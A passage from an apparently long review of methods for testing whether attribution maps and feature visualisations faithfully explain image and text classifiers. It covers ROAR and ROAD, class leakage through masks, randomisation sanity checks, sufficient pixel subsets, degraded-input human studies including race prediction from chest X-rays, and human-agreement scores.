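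ROAR also seems to favour maps of a certain shape. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods deleted whole objects, while the others scattered their deletions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reported a persistent bias towards blurry maps, which it called a "blurriness bias".

In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps was enough to bring its ROAR score level with those of the best methods in the comparison. Smoothing adds no information about the network, but it causes neighbouring pixels to be deleted together, which makes it harder for a new network to infer the missing content.

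### Masks that reveal the class

The pattern of deleted pixels, called the mask, can reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a task in which a model must decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A sensible attribution map marks the object, so the test deletes pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network never sees an object, but it can infer the class from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so a good map gets a very low score.

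Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask, x′ is the damaged picture, and I(A; B) is mutual information, the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the test should measure I(C; x′ | M), the information about the class that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. I(C; M) is the information about the class that leaks through the mask. The subtracted term offsets this leaked information when the mask is hard to recover from the damaged picture.

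In the left-or-right task with equally common classes, identifying the class takes one bit of information. The mask alone provides that bit, and the remaining pixels add nothing once the mask is known. If the deleted pixels have a recognisable colour, anyone can recover the mask from the picture, so the subtracted term is zero. The total is therefore one bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even though the object has been deleted.

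This leak may partly explain why several methods did worse than random deletion under ROAR. A mask that follows an object's outline may contain a lot of information about the class, unlike a random mask, which contains none. Rong and colleagues report that the leak is significant for popular attribution methods on real data.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each gap by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding a little noise, so that the mask is hard to see. It skips the retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation and avoids the objection that the test examines a different model. It also ranks methods more consistently whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. However, *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this interpolation works only for images, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias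 towards blurry maps in ROAD as well.

A leak can also make a worthless explanation look excellent. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined methods that train two networks together, a selector that picks the important pixels and a predictor that guesses the label from those pixels alone. One such method, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per picture.

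No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector sees the whole image, so it can identify the digit and encode it in its *choice* of pixel. ROAR would not detect this, because a network retrained on the selected pixels can learn the same code.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on pictures with random masks that kept each pixel with a probability of one half. The masks were unrelated to the digit, so EVAL-X had no code to learn. Given the pixels L2X chose, it was right 11.4% of the time, about chance for ten digits. For another method, INVASE, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. For their own method, REAL-X, which also trains its predictor on random masks, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

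The 11.4% figure is probably imprecise, because a random mask keeps about half of the 784 pixels and the evaluator would almost never have trained on an image showing only one pixel. The conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure. A more important limitation is that EVAL-X, as used here, tests whether the selected pixels predict the *true label*. To learn about a particular model, one would have to train the evaluator on that model's outputs instead.

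### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network and found that many maps hardly changed. A model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why this is a problem. Its gradients are w₁ and w₂, so changing what the model has learned must change a gradient-based explanation. A method that gives the same explanation for any values of w₁ and w₂ cannot be describing what the model learned.

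For a deep network, the researchers either randomised all the weights, one layer after another, or randomised a single layer and kept the rest. They then compared the new maps with the originals. A companion test compares the maps from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks. Given a handwritten zero, many methods produced maps showing a recognisable zero even when the network had trained on random labels and could only guess. The numerical comparisons were sometimes more favourable to the methods than the maps were, showing a change where the maps looked much the same to the eye.

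Failing the check is strong evidence against the maps in that setting, but it does not show that the method is insensitive to the weights in every setting. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains one digit on a blank background, any map can mark little except the digit. The researchers therefore built pictures with several objects, only one of which decided the label, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. On these tasks, plain gradients and Guided Backprop marked the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.

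Passing the randomisation check proves much less than failing it. A method that ranked the pixels in exactly the wrong order would also pass, because its maps would still change when the weights changed. Some researchers still treat a pass as confirmation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and inferred that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result is consistent with that inference, but it rules out only maps that do not depend on the weights.

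### Planting the answer

All these tests would be easier to judge if we knew which features the model used. Researchers can ensure this by giving pictures random labels, so that nothing in them predicts the label, and then stamping a small mark on every picture labelled "cat". A network that does better than chance on new pictures labelled and marked the same way must be using the mark. An explanation that attributes its predictions to ears is therefore wrong, even if it looks reasonable.

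The multi-object pictures apply a similar idea, and so do the artificial tasks that Jethani and colleagues used. Each example in those tasks has eleven random numbers. In one task, the label depends on the first two numbers if the eleventh is negative, and on the third to the sixth otherwise. The eleventh number therefore matters in every example, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete.

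REAL-X selected the switch every time. L2X selected it in 24.3% of cases and INVASE in 41.1%, although INVASE predicted the label slightly more accurately than REAL-X (71.3% against 70.1%). In L2X and INVASE, the selector can use the switch to choose the matching group of numbers without selecting the switch itself, and the predictor can infer the rest from that choice. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for troponin, which indicates heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of death. An explanation that listed only the scan would omit the reason for relying on it.

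Tests with planted features are unusually valuable because they can show that an explanation method is wrong. But a method that finds a planted feature may miss other features. For example, it could find a bright stamp in one corner of a picture but miss a faint pattern spread across the whole picture. Chaszczewicz also warns that results on datasets with known answers may not carry over to real ones.

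The fixed-target pictures of Ilyas and colleagues would make a harder test, because the ears cannot be the reason a classifier trained on those pictures labels ordinary ones correctly. An explanation method that credited the ears would be giving the kind of false but meaningful explanation that people are most likely to accept.

### Pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualisations, the computer-generated images that strongly activate a single unit, need their own tests. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone with access to a network can make these images show almost anything while the network still works normally.

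In one version, they started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualisation. The new circuit then works as follows, where k is a very large number and max(0, ·) turns negative values into zero:

B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

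A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. On a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced all the units in the last layer of the Inception-V1 network in this way, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The loss came from mistakes by the added classifier, which was right 99.49% of the time.

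A second method, which needed no classifier, added units that are inactive on natural pictures but respond to the much stronger activations that visualisation produces. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the model's accuracy.

The researchers acknowledge that few people will ever face a network rigged like this, so they also examined an ordinary Inception-V1. If a visualisation for "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualisation's activations were only about as similar to those from cat photographs as activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

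Even very simple units can have identical visualisations but respond differently to other inputs. Suppose one unit computes 0.9a + 0.1b and another computes 0.1a + 0.9b, where a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when a and b are 1, and their minimum of 0 when a and b are 0, so their visualisations would be identical. But when a = 1 and b = 0, the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs produce the highest and lowest activation does not guarantee a better prediction of other activations than guessing the midpoint. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

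### Similar behaviour, different explanations

The rigged networks behave normally on photographs but give misleading explanations. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) looked for a related problem in networks that nobody had tampered with. They asked whether networks that predict people's judgements can reveal the cues behind those judgements.

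The researchers used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for authenticity, meaning how real they looked. They took six existing image networks, kept their internal settings fixed, and trained a small output stage on each to predict the average rating. They repeated the training ten times per network with different random starting points and divisions of the data. Predictions from the best two networks, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, correlated with the ratings at 0.62 and 0.63. Because people's ratings are inconsistent, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.82.

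The researchers then compared attribution maps for the same images. Maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer, were very similar within one design, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, but agreed only weakly to moderately between designs. Maps from a method that covers small patches and records how the prediction changes had correlations near zero between most designs. Maps from a third method, LIME, also showed little agreement.

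All ten versions of each design shared the same fixed network and differed only in the small output stage, so their consistency is less impressive than it sounds. The maps may disagree between designs because the networks used different parts of the images, in which case every map could be faithful, or because some of the maps are wrong. Noise may also have lowered the agreement between the patch-covering maps, which were very fine-grained and came from a single trained version of each design. The researchers did not run randomisation checks on their own models.

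The networks may have matched people's ratings without using the features that people use, or the maps may have been wrong about which features the networks used. Good predictions are possible in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right. The cat classifier was a simpler case of the same problem, since it mostly agreed with an ear-detector without using ears.

One part of the study did separate two possible cues, authenticity and image quality. People had also rated the images for quality, and these ratings correlated with authenticity at 0.84. For two of the designs, VGG16 and VGG19, the researchers found that the authenticity predictions tracked quality more closely than authenticity. After they removed what quality could explain from both the authenticity ratings and the predictions, the correlation between the two was 0.01 for VGG16 and 0.03 for VGG19, neither distinguishable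 from zero. For the other four designs it was between 0.15 and 0.24. The researchers could run this check because they already suspected quality and had ratings for it. They would not have had ratings for a cue that nobody could see.

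## Human accuracy on degraded inputs

To look for cues that people can't see, researchers can mask, blur or filter a picture until people can no longer label it, then give the same picture to the model. If the model still labels the picture correctly, it must have used something left in it that people evidently did not recognise. An explanation that attributes the label to a feature people do recognise, such as an animal's ears, would be wrong, at least for the degraded picture.

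Human accuracy on degraded inputs is the share of those inputs that people label correctly. In this argument, it is a proxy for how much recognisable content is left. It measures how well people do the task themselves, not how often they think the model is right.

If the model also relies on the unrecognised content when the whole picture is present, explanations of its everyday outputs are unfaithful too, but that reliance needs separate evidence.

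### Keeping one pixel in twenty

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a picture that would keep a network confident. They call a set of pixels S a *sufficient input subset* if it is minimal and

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where c is the class the network predicts for the full picture, x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S replaced by the average value, f_c is the network's confidence in that class, and τ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.99. They found these subsets by backward selection:

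1. Start with the full picture and note the predicted class.
2. For each remaining pixel, measure how far the confidence would fall if that pixel were masked too.
3. Mask the pixel whose loss hurts the confidence least.
4. Repeat until every pixel is masked, and record the order.
5. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so a full search takes about 525,000 runs of the network. With τ at 0.99, the average subset contained 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, or 22 to 26 pixels. For ImageNet, where the same search would need about four billion runs per picture, the researchers used gradients to mask 100 pixels at a time.

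To measure accuracy, the researchers kept the last 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture, about 51 pixels. The first three columns below are for networks trained on full pictures. The last two are for new networks that they trained and tested on masked pictures.

| Network design | Full pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
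| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 9.98% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.08% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 10.02% | 92.60% | 53.66% |

On average, the original networks were even slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the full pictures.

Four people then labelled 100 of these pictures, ten from each class, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They saw each picture with 5% of its pixels, then 30%, then 50%, and their average accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2% respectively. People label about 94% of full CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour explains why people did slightly better than guessing at 5%, since they can associate a patch of blue with an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

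They call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that a network is highly confident in a class when people see nothing relevant in the input. They also found it in a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, and an example from a vision transformer, a newer design, looked similar. Their main numbers come from mid-2010s network designs and may not hold for current vision models.

### What the search contributes

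The 92% to 95% scores on selected pixels differ from ordinary accuracies because backward selection starts from the network's prediction for the full picture and searches for pixels that preserve it. If the search always succeeded, the network would score the same on the subsets as on the full pictures, whatever the subsets contained. But the search can fail. With 10% of the pixels kept in ImageNet pictures, one network's accuracy fell only from 77.21% to 73.87%, while another's fell from 76.13% to 45.14%.

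There are more than 10^80 ways to keep 51 pixels out of 1,024. The networks did no better than guessing on randomly chosen sets of pixels, so they have no general ability to recognise pictures with 95% of the pixels missing. The search found rare sets that suited one network.

Carter and colleagues found that the subsets one ResNet18 classified with 94.8% accuracy were much harder for other networks trained on full pictures. A second ResNet18 with the same design and training data but different random starting values scored 25.8%, a ResNet20 scored 29.2%, and a VGG16 scored 27.5%.

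The second ResNet18 scored 25.8%, only about seven points better than the 19.2% people scored, although the two figures come from different sets of pictures. If the human score is evidence that people do not recognise what the first network used, the second network's score is nearly as strong evidence that it does not either. Most of the apparent gap between human and machine vision is a gap between the network that guided the search and both people and the second network.

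This does not support the explanation that the first network recognises cats by their ears. If it labels 51 scattered pixels "cat" and no ears are visible in them, it did not use visible ears on that masked picture. But the human accuracy score adds little to that conclusion, and it can't show that image classifiers typically use content that people don't recognise.

### Shared signals or a code in the mask?

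Networks trained on full pictures usually misclassify one another's subsets, yet new networks trained on those subsets do very well. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real patterns in the dataset that any architecture can learn. If so, the networks misclassify one another's subsets only because each learned a different selection of those patterns.

The full results suggest another explanation.

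| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on them | New network trained on them | Accuracy of the new network | Same design trained on full pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | ResNet18 | 92.53% | 95.17% |
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | VGG16 | 92.47% | 93.69% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | ResNet20 | 94.88% | 92.52% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | VGG16 | 94.88% | 93.69% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | ResNet20 | 92.05% | 92.52% |
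| VGG16 | 93.27% | ResNet18 | 92.57% | 95.17% |

The new networks' accuracy mostly tracks that of the network that chose the pixels. A ResNet20 is 92.52% accurate on full pictures but 94.88% accurate on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 selected. Deleting 95% of a picture cannot add information about the object in it, but it can add information about the ResNet18's answer, because the search used the whole picture and kept the pixels that supported that answer. The new network may have learned to infer the answer from which pixels were kept, much as a single well-chosen pixel revealed the digit in the L2X experiment.

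The same pattern holds for corrupted pictures. On a version of the test set with added noise, motion blur and similar damage, a ResNet20 trained on full pictures scored 69.44%. The same design scored 75.14% when trained on the ResNet18's selections, nearly the same as the 75.08% of a ResNet18 with full pictures. VGG16's accuracy fell from 74.14% on full pictures to 70.42% on pixels selected by a ResNet20, which itself scored 70.65% on them.

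Carter and colleagues guarded against one leak by basing the search on the class the network predicted, not the true class. The mask therefore could not reveal the right answer for a picture the network had misclassified. This would explain why the new networks reach only about the accuracy of the network that chose the pixels.

The researchers also tested the new networks on full pictures. Among the networks trained with random crops and flips, those trained on selected pixels scored 11% to 14%, and those trained on random pixels scored 21% to 37%. One would expect this if the networks trained on selected pixels had learned a code that full pictures don't contain. Without the crops and flips, however, VGG16 did better when trained on selected pixels than on random pixels, and the researchers warn that full pictures are very unfamiliar to all of these networks.

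None of this rules out shared signals, and both explanations may be partly right. A direct test would be to erase the colours of the 51 pixels and train a network on their positions alone. If the network still scored around 90%, the mask would be enough to identify the class.

Random masks can't leak the class, so they provide cleaner evidence. New networks trained on a random 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels were right about half the time, and those trained on a random 10% of ImageNet pixels did about as well as the retrained networks of Hooker and colleagues. Scattered pixels therefore contain a signal about the class. The human results don't show whether people can use it, because the four participants labelled only pixels that the search had selected.

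### How good is the human figure?

The small sample of four participants is a minor problem. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 27% for the average person's accuracy on these 100 pictures. Even the top of that range is far below 94%. However, the 94% figure comes from a 2011 blog post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, not from the same four people.

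Practice matters more, because the participants saw no training images. They can be fairly compared with networks trained only on full pictures, since those networks had no practice on masked pictures either. But the new networks were trained on masked pictures with the correct labels, so when their 92% to 95% accuracy is compared with the participants' 19.2%, the networks had practice that the participants lacked.

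The figures for 30% and 50% may be slightly too high, because by then participants had already seen sparser versions of the same pictures.

People's scores also depend on how the pixels are removed. Tadros, Cullen and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Neural Network Scene Classification from Degraded Images*, drew fine grids over photographs and found essentially no effect on people's scores, even when the grid covered every other pixel. Carter's participants, with half the pixels left, were wrong almost a third of the time. The tasks differ a great deal, since Tadros and colleagues used photographs with 64 times as many pixels and asked only whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. But an even grid also leaves shapes intact in a way that irregular holes do not. A low human score can therefore mean either that a picture no longer contains anything recognisable or only that the damage makes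 its content hard to see.

### When people do better

Tadros and colleagues found that people were more accurate than networks on damaged photographs, with damage that was not chosen to suit any network. They used 35 versions of each of 200 photographs, including the original. Most of the changes were blur, noise, grids or scrambled blocks. They analysed answers from 207 people, each of whom saw every scene only once, so that seeing a clear version could not help them with a blurred one.

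| | Original pictures | All versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3% | 87.0% |
| PlacesNet | 98.5% | 74.1% |
| InOutNet | 98.0% | 76.3% |
| Average colour only | 69.0% | 67.6% |

PlacesNet and InOutNet use AlexNet, a network design from 2012. The last row shows a simple classifier that uses only each picture's average hue, saturation and brightness.

On the most heavily blurred and scrambled pictures, this simple classifier beat both the networks and the people. An explanation such as "the picture is mostly blue and bright" is meaningful to people, even though the argument at the start of this section implies that the classifier used something they did not recognise. People can see average colour, but they may not know how well it predicts the label, or may not think of relying on it. To label a picture correctly, people must both see a feature and know what it indicates, so a low score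 could mean either that they couldn't see the feature or that they didn't know how to use it.

High human accuracy is also weak evidence that a model uses the same cues as people, for the same reason that the cat classifier's agreement with an ear-detector proved little. If their errors were independent, people and InOutNet would agree on about 69% of the pictures. Tadros and colleagues measured agreement somewhat above that level but far below the possible maximum.

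### Enough is not the same as used

Suppose a classifier divides a picture into 20 patches, each containing one unit of evidence for "cat", and answers "cat" when the total is at least two. Any two patches are sufficient for that answer, but deleting any two from the full picture leaves 18 units and doesn't change it. By the definition of use adopted earlier, the label on the full picture therefore does not depend on any pair of patches.

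Backward selection would still return two patches, but which two would depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. Something similar happened with the real networks. In ResNet20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the pictures, but the cluster moved towards the centre when Carter and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to break ties differently.

On ImageNet, the faster, gradient-based search often selected pixels near the borders. In an image of a pizza, it kept the plate and the table but not the pizza. In others, it kept some bamboo beside a panda and patches of sky around a traffic light. Carter and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But on CIFAR-10, the same search also favoured the edges, while the original search did not. They rightly point out that both kinds of subset are sufficient, but for the same reason, neither shows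 which pixels a network relies on when it has the whole image.

Misclassified pictures had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them and lower confidence would normally call for more pixels. This is some evidence that the size of the subset is related to how well the network does on the full picture, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the particular pixels in the subset.

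### Questions reduced to a word

Text offers a useful comparison, because people can read every word that remains. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the word that a model needed least and stopped before its answer changed. They measured a word's importance as

g(x_i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i)

which is the fall in the model's confidence in its answer y when word x_i is missing. In practice they approximated this with gradients. To find even shorter versions, they also explored several deletions at each step.

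In one example, a model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The researchers tested models on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question or the second sentence, leaving an average of between 1.5 and 2.3 words. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and gave the original and shortened versions to separate groups of crowd workers.

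| Task | People, original | People, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1, a score for overlap with the right answer) | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.40% | 27.66% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40% | 52.66% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.20% | 60.60% |

The models scored 100% on both versions, but only because the researchers had picked examples the models got right and allowed only deletions that preserved the answer.

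The SNLI rows need some care because a person who sees one stray word may lean towards "contradicts" or "neither", which raises those scores and lowers the score for "follows". The plain average of the three rows falls from 69% to 47%, which is a clear loss but still above the 33% expected from guessing.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, rather than a hidden signal about Tesla in the word "did", because nothing in training taught the models to become less certain when a question stops making sense. A model can then keep its answer because nothing pushes it towards another, and the full paragraph is still there to supply one. The same may be true of masked pictures. A network that stays confident when shown 51 pixels may be using evidence that people miss, or its confidence may not fall when the evidence is removed.

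The most informative deletion in the examples was the first one made to the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The accompanying paragraph gave the practice locations of two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, before the game. Without the word "Broncos", a person could not tell which team the question meant, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. Because the rest of the input was intact, this is direct evidence that the model did not use the word on that question. An explanation that the model matched "Broncos" to the paragraph would be plausible but false.

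Later deletions are harder to interpret because a word's importance depends on which other words remain. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the researchers deleted only the word that mattered least. We may therefore learn little about how a model handled the full question from what it uses when most of the question is missing.

### Race in X-rays

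A striking use of degraded inputs comes from medicine. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient from the group higher than a random patient from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was between 0.98 and 0.99, and it stayed above 0.95 when they tested a network on a collection from elsewhere.

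The researchers then filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. The networks still performed well on high-pass images so degraded that it was not clear to the researchers and radiologists that they were X-rays at all.

This design avoids two of the problems with selected pixels. Every picture went through the same filter, so the filter could not reveal the patient's group, and no network's answers influenced what was removed. However, according to the study's preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), the researchers trained new models on the filtered pictures. The results therefore show that the information survives filtering, but not that a network trained on ordinary X-rays uses what survives. When the researchers blurred only the test pictures, the AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72, and with added noise it was between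 0.74 and 0.80.

The study describes the filtered pictures as unrecognisable but reports no human score for them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later measured human accuracy on *unfiltered* X-rays in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, to judge patients' race from 480 X-rays. The radiologists did only marginally better than guessing, whereas predictions from the internal features of a model called CheXzero reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients.

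The radiologists had no practice at this task, whereas the researchers had trained a small output stage on CheXzero's features with the correct labels. Still, the radiologists could hardly do the task with the full image, so their failure on a filtered one doesn't show that the filter removed something they normally rely on.

#### What were the networks picking up?

Gichoya and colleagues checked several possible explanations for how networks predict race from images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, disease labels reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment still did well. The researchers could not find any specific image feature that explained the result.

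Others have since found some candidates for what carries the information about race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether it is shades of grey rather than physical structure. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that Burns and colleagues could identify race from intensity histograms alone. A histogram counts how many pixels have each shade and discards their positions, so it contains no recognisable anatomy.

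Part of the signal that models use to predict race from chest X-rays seems to come from how technicians take the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) makes this connection in its title, and *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* (2026) names view position as a major contributor in its review of earlier work. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) linked predictions of Black race to more conspicuous bones, a smaller upper lung volume and a lower collarbone. An expert panel judged the lung and collarbone cues to be likely confounders. Portable X-rays, usually taken at the bedside, tend to show a higher collarbone, and the panel suspected that portable machine use differed between groups.

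*RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found similar evidence in heart scans. A network predicted race very accurately from whole magnetic resonance images but poorly from images cropped tightly around the heart.

These studies do not establish how much each cue contributes, though the single-equipment results suggest that no single cue accounts for the whole effect. Some of the cues are easy to see. A radiologist can tell whether a collarbone sits high in the picture but has no reason to connect that with race. People scored near chance partly because they could not perceive some features and partly because they did not know to use others that they could see, as with average colour in the scene photographs.

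It is also uncertain whether models built for diagnosis use any of this. In *Reading Race*, researchers froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new output layer to predict race from its internal features. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, so the features contained information about race. That doesn't mean the network's own output depended on it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* also draws this distinction. Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use race to produce different outcomes, but acknowledge that their study did not establish any new disparity.

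### Using people to check the damage

Human accuracy is more useful as a check on the experimenter's changes than as a test of the model. Suppose ears are the only visible sign of a cat in some pictures, which also contain a hidden pattern. An experimenter makes two versions of each picture, one without the ears and one without the pattern, and asks people and three classifiers whether each version shows a cat.

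| Who answers | Ears removed, pattern kept | Pattern removed, ears kept |
|---|---|---|
| People | No | Yes |
| Classifier that uses only ears | No | Yes |
| Classifier that uses only the pattern | Yes | No |
| Classifier that accepts either | Yes | Yes |

Most of the experiments in this section correspond to the middle column. If a classifier's output there is "yes" and people say "no", the classifier doesn't need visible ears. We also need the right-hand column to tell whether the classifier ignores ears or accepts either cue. The explanation "it saw ears" would be false in the first case and half true in the second.

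People's answers can confirm that the ears are gone in one version and still recognisable in the other. But people would answer "yes" with or without the pattern, so their answers cannot confirm that the experimenter has removed it. To check that, the experimenter would need to know enough about the pattern to build a detector that responds to it.

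## Human agreement, ratings and predictions as tests

Researchers can ask people about the model and its explanations instead of asking them to label damaged pictures. People may mark the parts of an input that they think matter, so that a computer can measure how well an explanation overlaps with the marks. They may also rate explanations, estimate how often the model is right, or study some explained outputs and then predict what the model will do with a new input.

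Suppose again that a classifier relies on a pattern nobody can see, and someone explains its answers by pointing to the cats' ears. The explanation will overlap well with what people mark, and will probably earn good ratings, because people use ears too. It also gives them no reason to doubt the classifier's accuracy. But someone who believes it will expect the classifier to miss a cat whose ears are under a hat, and will usually be wrong. Of the four tests, only predicting outputs could expose a plausible but false explanation. Most prediction studies have instead tested whether explanations help people.

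### Overlap with what people mark

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare two sets of pixels or words. G is the set that people marked as important, for example by drawing a box around the object. S is the set that an attribution method picked out. The researchers compute three scores:

Ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

Saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

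If people outline a dog that covers 400 pixels and the map marks 200 pixels, all on the dog's face, saliency coverage is 1 and the other two scores are 0.5. All three are 0 if the map marks only the background.

The scores let an analyst sort thousands of pictures instead of inspecting a few. Among the low-scoring pictures, Boggust and colleagues found an electric locomotive that the classifier had labelled correctly, although the map highlighted the tracks around it. The classifier can also be wrong when the score is high. In one picture, the map closely matched the human marks on a truck clearing snow, but the classifier called it a pickup instead of a snowplough.

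These readings hold only if the map is faithful, which Boggust and colleagues treat as a separate question. A low score for a faithful map is a useful discovery about the model, but overlap is misleading as a test of the map itself. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that researchers who use it this way assume the classifier relies on human-like features. If a classifier recognises wolves only by the snow, a faithful map marks the snow and scores zero, while a filter that traces the animal's outline without using the classifier scores well. This bias towards false explanations grows as the model departs further from human perception.

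### Ratings, and a computer that imitates them

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues present PASTA, a collection of 633,000 ratings from 24 trained annotators, covering 20 explanation methods for image classifiers. The first question is whether the explanation is consistent with how the annotator would explain the predicted class, which is close to a definition of plausibility. The others are about whether people can trust and understand the explanation, and how much it changed after the researchers altered the image.

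The researchers then trained a network to predict the ratings. An existing vision-language model converts the picture, with the heatmap drawn over it, into a list of numbers. A small network turns these numbers and the class label into a predicted rating. On the first question, the best version's predictions correlated with the annotators' most common rating at 0.50, compared with 0.84 for a single annotator. The 0.84 is probably inflated, since each annotator's own vote helped decide which rating was most common.

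For validation, the more serious problem is that the classifier is not an input to the scoring network. If two classifiers give a picture the same label, the same heatmap gets the same score for both, even if one relies on the ears and the other on the grass. More training data would not enable the network to detect that difference.

Kazmierczak and colleagues propose using the score alongside measures of faithfulness, and they show what happens without them. RISE, an existing attribution method, covers a picture with random masks and weights each mask by the classifier's confidence in the class. They changed the weight to

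w = λ · (predicted rating) + (1 − λ) · (classifier's confidence)

At λ = 1 the classifier no longer affects the map. For one picture of a building, increasing λ from 0 to 1 raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 and lowered a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. For a second picture, the predicted rating also rose, from 2.82 to 3.15, but the faithfulness measure barely changed.

They also used the score to choose the best-liked map for each picture. Average faithfulness was 0.063 with this approach, compared with 0.058 across all the methods, and they conclude that explanations can be more interpretable without being less faithful. But faithfulness is measured here as a correlation, and both figures are so close to zero that the maps had little faithfulness to begin with.

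### Estimates of the model's accuracy

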